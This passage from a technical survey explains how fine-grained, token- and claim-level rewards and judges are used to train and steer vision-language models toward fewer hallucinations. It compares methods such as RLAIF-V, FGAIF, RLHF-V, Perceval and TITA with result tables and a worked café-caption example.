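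A second experiment gives clearer evidence that TLDR flags real errors. TLDR flagged 25 of 800 captions by GPT-4V. When GPT-4V received the flagged words, it changed 21 of the 25 captions, and human annotators judged 12 better, 7 about the same and 2 worse. When it was asked to correct the errors without seeing the flagged words, it changed 15, and 2 improved. So at least 12 of the 25 flagged captions probably contained real errors. In a small trial, people corrected captions about three times as fast with the flags as without them.

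The experiment does not show how many errors TLDR missed, and a flag rate of 3% is suspiciously low. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13.6% of GPT-4V's image descriptions on a different test named an object that was not there, even though that test counts only common objects. The images and prompts differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a scorer trained on planted errors overlooks many real ones.

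Fu and colleagues left reinforcement learning with TLDR's scores to future work, but they found that training the scorer improved the underlying model. When they put the original word-predicting layer back and applied the training changes at a quarter of their strength, Llama 3.2's accuracy on a counting test rose from 55.0% to 67.5%, and PaliGemma's from 69.2% to 71.7%. At full strength, PaliGemma's accuracy fell to 12.5%. They also report fewer hallucinations, but they measured these with TLDR itself.

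### One sentence, seven claims

Claim checking starts with text that a model wrote. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) and RLAIF-V both use a language model to split the text into claims and a vision-language model to check each one. The faulty sentence from the café caption, "A dog lies under the table, next to three empty chairs," could be checked this way.

FGAIF gives the language model (ChatGPT) the surrounding text as well, so that it can replace "she" with "the woman" and each claim makes sense by itself. FGAIF sorts the claims into objects, attributes and relations. RLAIF-V leaves them unsorted, turns each one into a yes-or-no question, and records the probability the judge gives each answer. The probabilities below are invented.

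| Claim | Type | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Object | Is there a dog? | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| There is a table | Object | Is there a table? | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| There are chairs | Object | Are there chairs? | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| There are three chairs | Attribute | Are there three chairs? | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The chairs are empty | Attribute | Are the chairs empty? | 0.85 | 0.15 |
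| The dog lies under the table | Relation | Does the dog lie under the table? | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The dog is next to the chairs | Relation | Is the dog next to the chairs? | 0.35 | 0.65 |

RLAIF-V counts the claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes". This sentence has three, so it lowers the answer's score by three. If another answer to the same prompt differed only in saying "Three empty chairs stand at the table" instead of this sentence, it would score three points higher and become the preferred answer of the pair.

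FGAIF labels each type of claim separately. The sentence gets one label for objects (wrong), one for attributes (right) and one for relations (wrong), however many claims of each type failed.

The RLAIF-V rule subtracts three points for one invented dog because the sentence mentions it in three claims, but it would subtract only one for a red awning. The penalty for an error depends on how the language model happens to split the text. Both methods leave out subjective statements, so "She seems relaxed" doesn't affect either score. Neither method penalises the missing queue.

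### Three reward models in place of one

Jing and Du used LLaVA 1.5, the successor to the original LLaVA, to check the claims, citing earlier findings that models seldom hallucinate when a task needs only a short verdict. This seems optimistic for models of that period. In Jing and Du's own tests, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of POPE's questions about whether an object is present. LLaVA 1.5 is better, but in Yu and colleagues' tests, its 7-billion-parameter version correctly answered only 73.5% of the yes-or-no questions in AMBER, another hallucination benchmark.

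From 3,500 labelled examples, Jing and Du trained three reward models, one each for objects, attributes and relations. Each model reads the image, the prompt and the answer, and predicts a label at the last token of every sub-sentence. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, then trains with PPO on 14,000 examples. At the last token of each sub-sentence it receives the reward

r = −(w_obj · r_obj + w_att · r_att + w_rel · r_rel),

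where each r on the right is one reward model's hallucination score and each w is a weight. All other tokens get zero. With every weight at 1 and a score of 1 for an error, the sentence about the dog would receive −2. The whole procedure ran on a server with four A100 graphics processors and needed no annotators.

Jing and Du replaced the three models with a single one to isolate the effect of the finer rewards. They trained it on machine-labelled data, using the same method as Sun and colleagues' whole-answer model.

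| Version | Captions with an invented object | POPE, F1 | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 22.0% | 66.4 | 76% |
| FGAIF without reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 81.0 | 67% |
| FGAIF with one whole-answer reward | 7.0% | 81.4 | 60% |
| FGAIF with three fine-grained rewards | 6.2% | 83.4 | 36% |

On MMHal-Bench, the finer rewards made a large difference of about 23 of its 96 questions. On the other two tests they added little, and most of the improvement over the original LLaVA came before reinforcement learning. FGAIF uses the same base model as LLaVA-RLHF, so that earlier improvement presumably comes from extra supervised training. FGAIF's captions are also less than a third as long as the original LLaVA's, which gives them fewer chances to name an absent object.

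The whole-answer version lacks both separate error types and a reward for each sub-sentence, so the comparison changes two things at once. Removing only the object reward model raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 36% to 56%. Removing the attribute model raised it to 45%, and removing the relation model raised it to 44%. Separate error types therefore seem to matter, especially the object type.

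### From claims to a preference

RLAIF-V uses the claims to build training pairs for DPO. The policy answers each prompt several times with different random seeds. The judge scores the answers as above, and in each pair the answer with fewer rejected claims is treated as the better one. To remove the most obvious incentive to say less, Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the better answer is too short, until the average lengths of better and worse answers differ by less than one word.

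They repeated the cycle four times, with 4,000 prompts each time, to keep the pairs current as the policy changed. The policy was LLaVA 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was LLaVA-NeXT with 34 billion. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, and training took 6 hours. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. In a separate set of 146 answers that people checked for hallucinations of any kind, the share containing one fell from 67.1% to 44.5%.

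In an unusually clear ablation of claim splitting, Yu and colleagues had the same judge give each complete answer one quality score, then trained a policy on the resulting pairs. They also tried a smaller judge and an equal amount of data from *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of GPT-4V feedback on whole answers. "Agreement" below is the share of pairs in which people found the preferred answer at least as good as the other.

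| Source of the preferences | Agreement | Descriptions with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one score per answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, one score per answer (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on a single score per answer left the policy at almost the same level as LLaVA 1.5 before training (54.5%). When scoring individual claims, a 12-billion-parameter judge produced better training data than GPT-4V did in VLFeedback, although people agreed with its preferences slightly less often than with GPT-4V's.

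That last comparison also reflects where the answers came from. In RLAIF-V, both answers in a pair come from the policy itself, so they share a style and differ mainly in content. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the better answers with human-written ones. The share of descriptions with an invented object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, even though the human answers were more accurate. They suspect that the policy learned superficial differences in wording.

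These results support finer labels but provide little evidence about finer rewards. DPO trains the policy only on which of two answers is better, not on which claim the judge rejected.

### A signal from the policy's own vision encoder

*Fine-Grained Verifiers* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FiSAO, a method that uses the policy's own image encoder instead of a judge. Such encoders often come from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The dot product of a word's vector and the image's vector therefore gives a rough score for how well they match.

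Cui and colleagues first tested the scores on captions of 5,000 COCO images. Single object words generally scored lower when the object was invented than when it was real. Whole sentences scored nearly the same whether or not they mentioned an invented object, presumably because one wrong word changes a sentence's vector very little.

To turn scores into rewards, they calculated one average score for correct object words and another for invented ones. A word gets a positive reward if it scores more than a set margin above the average for correct words, and a negative reward if it scores more than the same margin below the average for invented words. If the averages are 60 and 50 and the margin is 10, "awning" at 74 gets a positive reward, "dog" at 35 a negative one, and "waiter" at 58 none. They then trained the policy with PPO.

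Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with this method took about six hours on four A100 processors, or 24 processor-hours, compared with 432 for labelling and training in RLAIF-V. The two averages depend on correct object labels for the training images, although Cui and colleagues describe the method as needing no additional data. The method also rewards only words from a list of common objects, so "red" in "red awning" earns no reward.

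| Version of LLaVA 1.5 | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.3% | 11.3% |
| PPO without token rewards | 55.3% | 11.4% |
| FiSAO, margin 5 | 53.3% | 10.8% |
| FiSAO, margin 10 | 39.9% | 9.9% |
| FiSAO, margin 20 | 56.5% | 13.6% |

PPO did not help without the token rewards, so the gain at a margin of 10 comes from them. But the gain almost disappears at a margin of 5, and at 20 the policy is worse than the untrained model. If the team picked the margin using this same test, 39.9% is optimistic.

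Whole-answer methods did about as well as FiSAO at reducing the share of faulty captions. In Cui and colleagues' tests, training on human preferences lowered that share to 38.7% and VLFeedback lowered it to 40.3%, but neither reduced the share of invented objects. POVID, an earlier method that builds its training pairs artificially with help from a GPT model, did better than FiSAO on both measures, with 35.2% of captions faulty and 8.3% of objects invented.

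### After LLaVA

FGAIF, RLAIF-V and FiSAO all made their largest gains on models from 2023 (LLaVA and, for FiSAO, InstructBLIP), which very often named objects that weren't in the image. A better starting model makes fewer of these errors, so there are fewer to remove. When Yu and colleagues used the stronger OmniLMM as both policy and judge, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The relative reduction was about the same as for LLaVA 1.5, but the share fell by only 15 percentage points, compared with 44 for LLaVA 1.5.

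Later methods also use machine-made labels but get them from a different source. In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues compare each token's probability given the original image with its probability given a corrupted copy. If "awning" is just as probable with the corrupted image, it probably came from patterns in text. This method needs no labelled data, but it measures whether a word depends on the image, not whether the word is correct. It can therefore miss the error when a model misreads a green awning as red, because that mistake also depends on the image.

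*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) leaves the policy unchanged and trains only a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, which adjusts the policy's choice of each token during generation. The paper reports improvements for Qwen2.5-VL, which is more recent than the LLaVA family, so the benefit of token-level scores is not limited to the weakest models.

*VaPR* (2025) uses DPO pairs in which the worse answer is a "hard negative", a wrong answer that is difficult to tell from a right one. Other work continues to check claims. ClaimDiff-RL does so with a judge, and *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* trains a dedicated model to extract claims and compare them with the image.

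Some recent work stops at detection. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) turns a token-level analysis of hallucinations into a lightweight detector. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers only text, distinguishes its detector from a reward model because the detector is meant to locate errors, but suggests that the detector's output could also serve as a dense reward. TLDR has the form of a reward model, but its published tests are also mostly about detection.

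### Does the policy inherit the judge's blind spots?

If a judge cannot tell "in front of" from "behind" and answers "yes" to both, it does not penalise a caption that wrongly puts the waiter behind the woman, so training does not correct the error. A biased judge can do more damage. If a goat lies under the café table and the judge accepts "dog" but rejects "goat", training favours the false caption.

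Current models could still make such mistakes, since Ma and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes sticks with a wrong guess after seeing the image.

RLAIF-V allows a partial test, because Yu and colleagues report results for the judge as well as the policy.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 before | LLaVA 1.5 after | Judge (LLaVA-NeXT 34B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
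| Answers with any hallucination, judged by people | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% |

After training, the policy hallucinated less than its judge, so it did not simply copy the judge's behavior. This is possible because the judge only has to check claims, which is easier than writing a description without errors. OmniLMM improved even when it judged its own answers. People found hallucinations in 52.7% of its answers before training and 35.6% after.

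But a judge's mistakes seem to carry over to the policy trained on its labels. In the claim-splitting experiment, the 12-billion-parameter judge agreed with people less often than the 34-billion-parameter one. The policy trained on the smaller judge's labels named absent objects in 33.0% of descriptions, compared with 20.6% for the policy trained on the larger judge's labels.

The gains were also uneven. For LLaVA 1.5, invented objects fell by 81% but hallucinations of all kinds fell by only 34%, and OmniLMM shows nearly the same gap. This could be because the judges check objects well but have blind spots for other claims, or because other errors are harder for the policy to correct. The different test questions may also explain part of the gap. A more direct test would collect claims that the judge gets wrong and measure whether the policy makes those errors more or less often after training.

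Planted errors avoid the problem in one respect, because their labels come from the edit, not from a model's reading of the image. FiSAO is the most exposed because its policy and scorer share an encoder. If that encoder produces almost the same vector with and without some detail, the reward cannot train the policy to detect it. FiSAO's results fit this concern. Its captions named fewer absent objects, but its POPE score for answering questions about which objects are present went from 85.9 to 85.7. The policy may have become more cautious about what it mentions without getting better at recognising what is there.

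## How does a score for one phrase change the model?

RLAIF-V checks every claim in an answer, but its training doesn't specifically target the false ones. Designing a fine-grained reward therefore means choosing separately how finely the scorer judges an answer and how finely training applies the result.

### Judging finely and applying finely

Many methods score an answer in parts but then apply one number to all its tokens. ClaimDiff-RL turns its claim judgements into one reward per caption, and ViGoR uses its sentence scores only to choose a caption for rejection sampling. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) measures what share of a reference description's keywords appears in the policy's description. It combines this share with an image-text similarity score, a format check and a length penalty into one reward.

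Other methods start from a single score and divide it unevenly. *PRPO* (2026) and *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) give more of an answer's credit or blame to tokens that depend on the image. When no model has scored the reasoning, *Video-FLAIR* (2026) falls back on a rule that gives a sentence 0.20 if it contains an object and a box, and 0.15 if it contains a time in the video. These weightings pick out words that look visual, but those words may still be wrong. If a model misreads a green awning as red but gets the final answer right, "red" could receive extra credit.

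In the remaining combination, training applies each judgement to the words it concerns. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does this with people's corrections, and *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does it with a scorer called Perceval.

| | Applied to the whole answer | Applied to parts of the answer |
|---|---|---|
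| Judged as a whole | LLaVA-RLHF, basic GRPO | *PRPO*, *Not All Tokens See Equally* |
| Judged in parts | ViGoR, RLAIF-V, ClaimDiff-RL, *Perception Before Reasoning* | Fine-grained DPO, FGAIF, RLHF-V, Perceval |

### What one number does to every word

Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Training multiplies this advantage by each token's gradient, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely. A cap limits how far one update can push a token's probability, and a separate penalty keeps the model being trained close to the original.

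*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly a shared advantage targets hallucinations, using a text-only model that answered financial questions from documents. On average, only 2.8% of an answer's tokens were wrong, but 95% of groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error. When training penalises every token in a typical faulty answer, nearly all of those tokens are correct.

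*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related imbalance in vision-language models, in which a right answer depends mainly on reading the image correctly, but the reasoning text contributes more to the update.

### Correcting only the wrong words

In *RLHF-V* (CVPR 2024), annotators rewrote only the wrong segments of an answer instead of choosing the better of two answers. For example, an annotator would change "The café has a red awning" to "The café has a green awning", and the two versions would form a DPO pair. The correction supplies the right word, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' labels would only mark "red" as wrong.

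The team collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 16.5%.

Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected segments more weight:

log π(y) = (1/N) · [ Σ_unchanged log p(yᵢ) + γ · Σ_changed log p(yᵢ) ], with N = |unchanged| + γ · |changed|.

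Here p(yᵢ) is the probability of a token given the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the vertical bars count tokens. The weight γ on changed tokens is set to 5. Dividing by N prevents longer answers from getting higher scores. If each word of the awning sentence is one token, five are unchanged and one is changed, so N is 10. "Red" then carries half the weight, instead of the sixth it would carry under equal weighting.

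They trained Muffin, a model with a 13-billion-parameter language model, in under an hour on eight A100 processors. People then checked 146 answers, and the table shows the share with each kind of error.

| Version | Object | Position | Number | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, unchanged | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| Corrections, standard DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
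| Corrections, weighted DPO | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

The paper's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any error fell by 26%, and half of that drop came from ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short questions with human-written answers.

The weighting itself lowered the overall rate by only two points compared with standard DPO, or three answers out of 146. This may be because standard DPO already compares mostly the corrected words and what follows them. Before the first correction, both answers contain the same words in the same context, so their log-probabilities cancel out in the loss.

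With only 200 corrections, the model reached about the same hallucination rate as with 2,200 whole-answer preferences from LLaVA-RLHF. This is stronger evidence for collecting detailed feedback than for the weighted formula.

### From a list of wrong strings to an advantage

People cannot correct the new answers that a policy keeps producing during reinforcement learning, so Perceval, a process reward model, checks them automatically. Min and colleagues took most of Perceval's training questions from visual-search datasets, which ask about particular objects in large images, and added some mathematics and general questions. Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, answered each question three times. Gemini-2.5-Pro then checked the answers step by step and marked claims that contradicted the image, so the training data contained a model's real mistakes rather than planted errors like TLDR's.

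The team then fine-tuned the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL to write the same kind of check. Perceval first reasons about each claim in writing, then outputs either a fixed sentence confirming that the answer is correct or a list of the wrong strings, copied exactly from the answer.

A program searches the answer for each string. It sets a mask m to 1 for every token inside a matching string and to 0 for all others. The advantage A from GRPO then becomes

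A′ = A − α · m · |A|,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the question is how many empty chairs there are outside the café. Two of four answers correctly say three and get a reward of 1. The other two say four and get 0. The rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows claims from the reasoning in one right answer and one wrong one. It uses an α of 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.1 to make the effect easier to see.

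| Claim | Final answer | Flagged | A | A′, α = 0.5 | A′, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are three empty chairs" | Right | No | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "A dog lies under the table" | Right | Yes | +1 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| "The awning is green" | Wrong | No | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "There are four empty chairs" | Wrong | Yes | −1 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

### What the rule still gets wrong

The final answer still determines the sign of the advantage, so training reinforces the claim about the dog, though less than the words around it. Even if α were 1, the claim's advantage would only fall to zero. The true claim about the awning gets the full penalty because the model miscounted the chairs.

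These effects partly average out over many answers. Suppose a false claim has no influence on the final answer, so it appears equally often in right and wrong ones. If every advantage is +1 or −1, plain GRPO gives the claim an average advantage of zero, and Perceval's rule gives it −α. More generally, if a share q of the claim's appearances are in right answers, its average advantage is

q(1 − α) − (1 − q)(1 + α) = 2q − 1 − α.

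With α at 0.1, training still reinforces a false claim on average if more than 55% of its appearances are in right answers. Perceval can therefore remove false claims that don't affect the answer, but it may not remove those that often appear with right answers.

The correction also disappears when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If all four answers give the right number of chairs, every A is zero. Every A′ is then zero too, so all four could mention the dog without any penalty.

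String matching can also miss claims. If the answer contains "A dog lies under the table" and Perceval returns "a dog is lying under the table", the program finds no match and does not penalize the claim.

### Perceval against plain GRPO

Min and colleagues trained policies of both sizes with plain GRPO and with Perceval's adjustment. V* is a benchmark of questions about the attributes and positions of small objects in 191 high-resolution images. All scores are percentages.

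| Test | 3B, GRPO | 3B, Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, attributes | 86.95 | 90.43 | 85.22 | 86.09 |
| V*, positions | 69.73 | 72.37 | 82.89 | 86.84 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.13 | 48.75 | 53.55 | 54.49 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld (practical tasks) | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA (street and everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
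| MathVision (competition problems) | 23.36 | 26.32 | 27.96 | 30.92 |
| MathVista (mixed visual mathematics) | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.32 | 86.48 | 85.16 | 84.44 |

The paper's text describes the rise from 86.95 to 90.43 as a gain in judging position, but its results table lists these scores under attributes. The position score of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 69.73 to 72.37.

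Perceval did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but most of the gains are small. On V* as a whole, the smaller model answered about six more of the 191 questions correctly with Perceval than with plain GRPO, and the larger model about four more. Plain GRPO raised the smaller model's accuracy from 60.7% to 80.1%, compared with 83.3% for Perceval.

The gains in mathematics are more surprising, because the team applied Perceval only to perception questions during training and used plain GRPO for everything else. The team suggests that the policy got better at reading diagrams and charts. This is plausible, but the gain depends heavily on the penalty strength. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy.

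| Test | α = 0 (plain GRPO) | α = 0.03 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.10 | 81.68 | 83.25 | 78.53 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.17 | 63.09 | 64.92 | 61.78 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 22.70 | 26.32 | 22.04 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 84.44 | 85.04 | 84.56 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the MathVision score is higher than with plain GRPO, but it is lower at the other two settings. At 0.3, three of the four scores are worse than with plain GRPO. Min and colleagues attribute this to the flagged strings, which include harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, that a heavy penalty also punishes. The ChartQA score at 0.1 is 85.04 in this comparison but 86.48 in the main results.

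All these benchmarks score the final answer. They don't count false claims in the reasoning, so any improvement in grounding is indirect.

### Letting each claim set its own sign

Older methods that use PPO can already give different parts of an answer advantages of different signs. Wu et al. and Jing and Du, for example, train a second network, the value model, to predict the segment rewards still to come. A token's advantage reflects how much better or worse the rewards turn out than the value model predicted. A penalty for the dog can therefore also reach earlier words. This is useful if those words led to the mistake, but it may also penalize unrelated words.

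Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, confine credit to each sub-sentence and do without a value model. Their method, SCAPO, follows these rules:

- A sub-sentence that names any absent object gets a negative reward, even if its other objects are real.
- A sub-sentence that names no objects gets a small penalty, to discourage vague text.
- Any other sub-sentence gets a positive reward for objects that the answer hasn't mentioned before and a smaller one for repeats.

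The reward becomes the advantage of every token in the sub-sentence, without any comparison within a group. The sub-sentence about the dog is penalised even if the rest of the caption is good. But an earlier sentence that led to the mistake is not penalised for it.

The rewards come from a lookup table. Long and colleagues listed 160 object types and had a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, mark each one as present or absent in 5,000 COCO images. For each type, people checked 30 random labels at a time, and the team revised the instructions and relabelled until a fresh sample had no errors. The table records only whether objects are present, so it cannot be used to penalise errors such as calling an awning red when it is another colour.

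Long and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, using the same object labels. Their caption score for AMBER is the harmonic mean of the percentage of mentions that are not hallucinated and the percentage of the image's objects that the caption covers. The model scored 76.5 before either method was applied and 82.8 after SCAPO. After GRPO it scored 69.9, having learned to avoid errors by saying less.

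SCAPO's gain on AMBER is almost entirely in coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the hallucination rate barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On MMHal-Bench, hallucinations fell from 39.6% to 33.3%. With COCO's ordinary labels instead of the complete ones, SCAPO's AMBER coverage reached only 66.1%. Even so, its caption score works out at 78.1, well above GRPO's score with the complete labels. This supports applying rewards locally, although SCAPO also drops GRPO's group comparison, which could account for some of the difference.

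Li and colleagues warn that local rewards can introduce biases. Penalties alone can shorten answers, and a fixed bonus for every correct token can encourage padding. Li and colleagues instead give each wrong token −1 and each token in a true claim +N⁻/N⁺, where N⁻ and N⁺ are the numbers of wrong and true tokens. All other tokens get zero. In an answer with two wrong tokens and 20 true ones, each true token gets +0.1, so the rewards add up to zero. If nothing is wrong, every token gets zero, so adding safe claims brings no extra reward.

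BALTO penalises only the smallest set of words responsible for an error, so it would penalise "red" but not "awning". This also avoids the harm that Perceval's strings do to articles and prepositions. Across six tests, BALTO's combined score for faithfulness and informativeness was on average 2.7 points higher than that of the strongest alternative in each test. The tests used text-only models, and images may be harder because the checker has no written source to compare a claim with.

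Another rule addresses true claims in wrong answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, a method that finds the first wrong step in a failed answer, rewards everything before it and penalises everything after it. In the café example, training would reward "The awning is green" if it came before the miscount, but would still penalise a true claim that came after.

### Changing the answer without retraining

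A fine-grained scorer can also improve an answer without changing the policy's parameters. The policy writes an answer, and a scorer called Perceval checks it for a false claim. The program cuts the answer just before that claim, and the policy continues from there. The cycle repeats until Perceval finds no more errors or k rounds have passed. A second version also adds a short note at the cut to tell the policy what was wrong.

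Min and colleagues compared this with majority voting, in which the policy answers k times and the most common answer becomes the final answer. They used the 3-billion-parameter policy, which scored 83.3% on V* with a single answer.

| Method | V*, k = 8 | V*, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Cut and continue | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Cut, add a note and continue | 88.0% | 88.5% |

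Cutting and continuing added about six points at k = 16, twice as much as Perceval's adjustment added in training. On BLINK, it raised the score only from 48.8% to 49.5%. The team suspects that the note helps less because the policy saw few examples of self-correction in training.

The extra computation is hard to judge because Min and colleagues report no running times. Majority voting always requires k full answers. Cutting keeps the verified text and can stop early, but Perceval must write out another check each round.

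Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, choose between sentences as the policy writes. At each step, the policy proposes k possible next sentences. The method adds each one to the caption so far and calculates

s = w · r_hal + (1 − w) · r_rec.

The method keeps the sentence with the highest score s and repeats the process until the caption ends. The first reward, r_hal, comes from a small model trained on pairs of answers in which one has more hallucinations than the other. The second, r_rec, uses an object detector to estimate recall, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions. The user sets the weight w between 0 and 1.

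Suppose one proposed sentence names only a waiter and scores 0.9 for r_hal and 0.3 for r_rec. Another names a waiter, three chairs and the invented dog and scores 0.4 and 0.6. The first sentence has the higher combined score at w = 0.5 (0.60 to 0.50), but the second does at w = 0.25 (0.55 to 0.45). Mañas and colleagues suggest that a blind user might want a high w for safety, while someone generating captions to train another model might accept more errors to get more detail.

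LLaVA 1.5 was tested on COCO images with 30 proposals per sentence. In greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable token at each step.

| Setting | Mentioned objects that are invented | Captions with an invented object | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% |
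| w = 0 | 24.2% | 73.4% | 85.2% |

At w = 0.25, the share of invented objects is about half that of greedy decoding, with no loss of recall. The gains are smaller for a better model such as Llama 3.2 Vision, which had already had preference training. Setting w = 1 lowered the share of its captions with an invented object from 20.5% to 15.5%, but also lowered recall from 71.5% to 69.5%.

The improvement makes captioning slower. On one A100 processor, a caption took 1.35 seconds with greedy decoding, 6.8 seconds with 10 proposals per sentence and 14.8 seconds with 30. Selecting sentence by sentence is still much more efficient than selecting whole captions. With w at 1, choosing from five proposals per sentence led to fewer invented objects than choosing the best of 30 complete captions.

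*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* introduces TITA, which changes the policy's word choices without writing alternatives. It multiplies the policy's probability for each possible next token by the reward model's probability raised to the power λ. Suppose that after "The awning is", the policy gives "red" 0.6 and "green" 0.4, while the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ at 0.6, the combined probabilities after normalization are 0.39 for "red" and 0.61 for "green", so the policy writes "green".

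TITA trains its reward model on comparisons of whole answers, but applies its scores to smaller parts of an answer. For each image, the policy answers once from the original and several times from altered copies, for example with different contrast. It then merges the answers from the copies into one, and training treats the merged answer as better than the answer from the original image. If all the answers get a detail wrong, the merged answer can contain the same error.

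For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, TITA lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 37.1% to 10.5% and raised the time per answer from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. Critic-V, which gives feedback on complete answers, lowered the share to 18.1% and took 7.9 seconds per answer. With TITA, accuracy on POPE also rose from 91.3 to 96.1, so the policy did more than avoid naming objects. But the caption test counts only invented objects, so some of the drop could still come from captions that mention fewer objects.

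## How do we know that the reward model itself looks at the image?

The usual evidence that a scorer works is that people agree with it, as they mostly did with the judges in ClaimDiff-RL and RLAIF-V. But a judge can agree with people without using the image if something in the text reveals which answer is better, and its scores would then reward answers that sound right.

### Guessing from the text

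In most tests of judges, the judge sees an image, a question and two answers, and has to pick the answer that people preferred. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) ran six judges on two such tests, with and without the image. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
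|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |

On VL-RewardBench, the image raised accuracy by only 1.9 to 4.0 points. On the other test, two judges did slightly better without it.

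Zou and colleagues trace this to what they call informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it adds more explanation, context or detail to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred that answer in 68% of the pairs, so always picking it would score higher than any judge in the table did with the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) similarly observe in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that, in such tests, the answer that fits the image is usually also the more fluent one.

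The judges behaved much like that rule. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points higher when the more informative answer was right than when it was wrong. Its overall score implies that it was right in about 85% of the first kind of pair and 26% of the second, which is far below chance. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds, judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the bias, since GPT-4o's gap was still 45 points when the answers were equally long.

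One example shows a park bench and asks for the park's name. One answer correctly says that the name is not visible, and the other makes up a name and says it is inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the invented name. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the image did not show the name, so it could recognize that the name was missing but did not use this when judging the answers.

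Still, the judges made some use of the image. It helped more in pairs where the more informative answer was wrong, and the bias grew when the image was missing. The models are also fairly old, and the bias was already weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash (41 points) than in GPT-4o.

### Three benchmarks for judges and reward models

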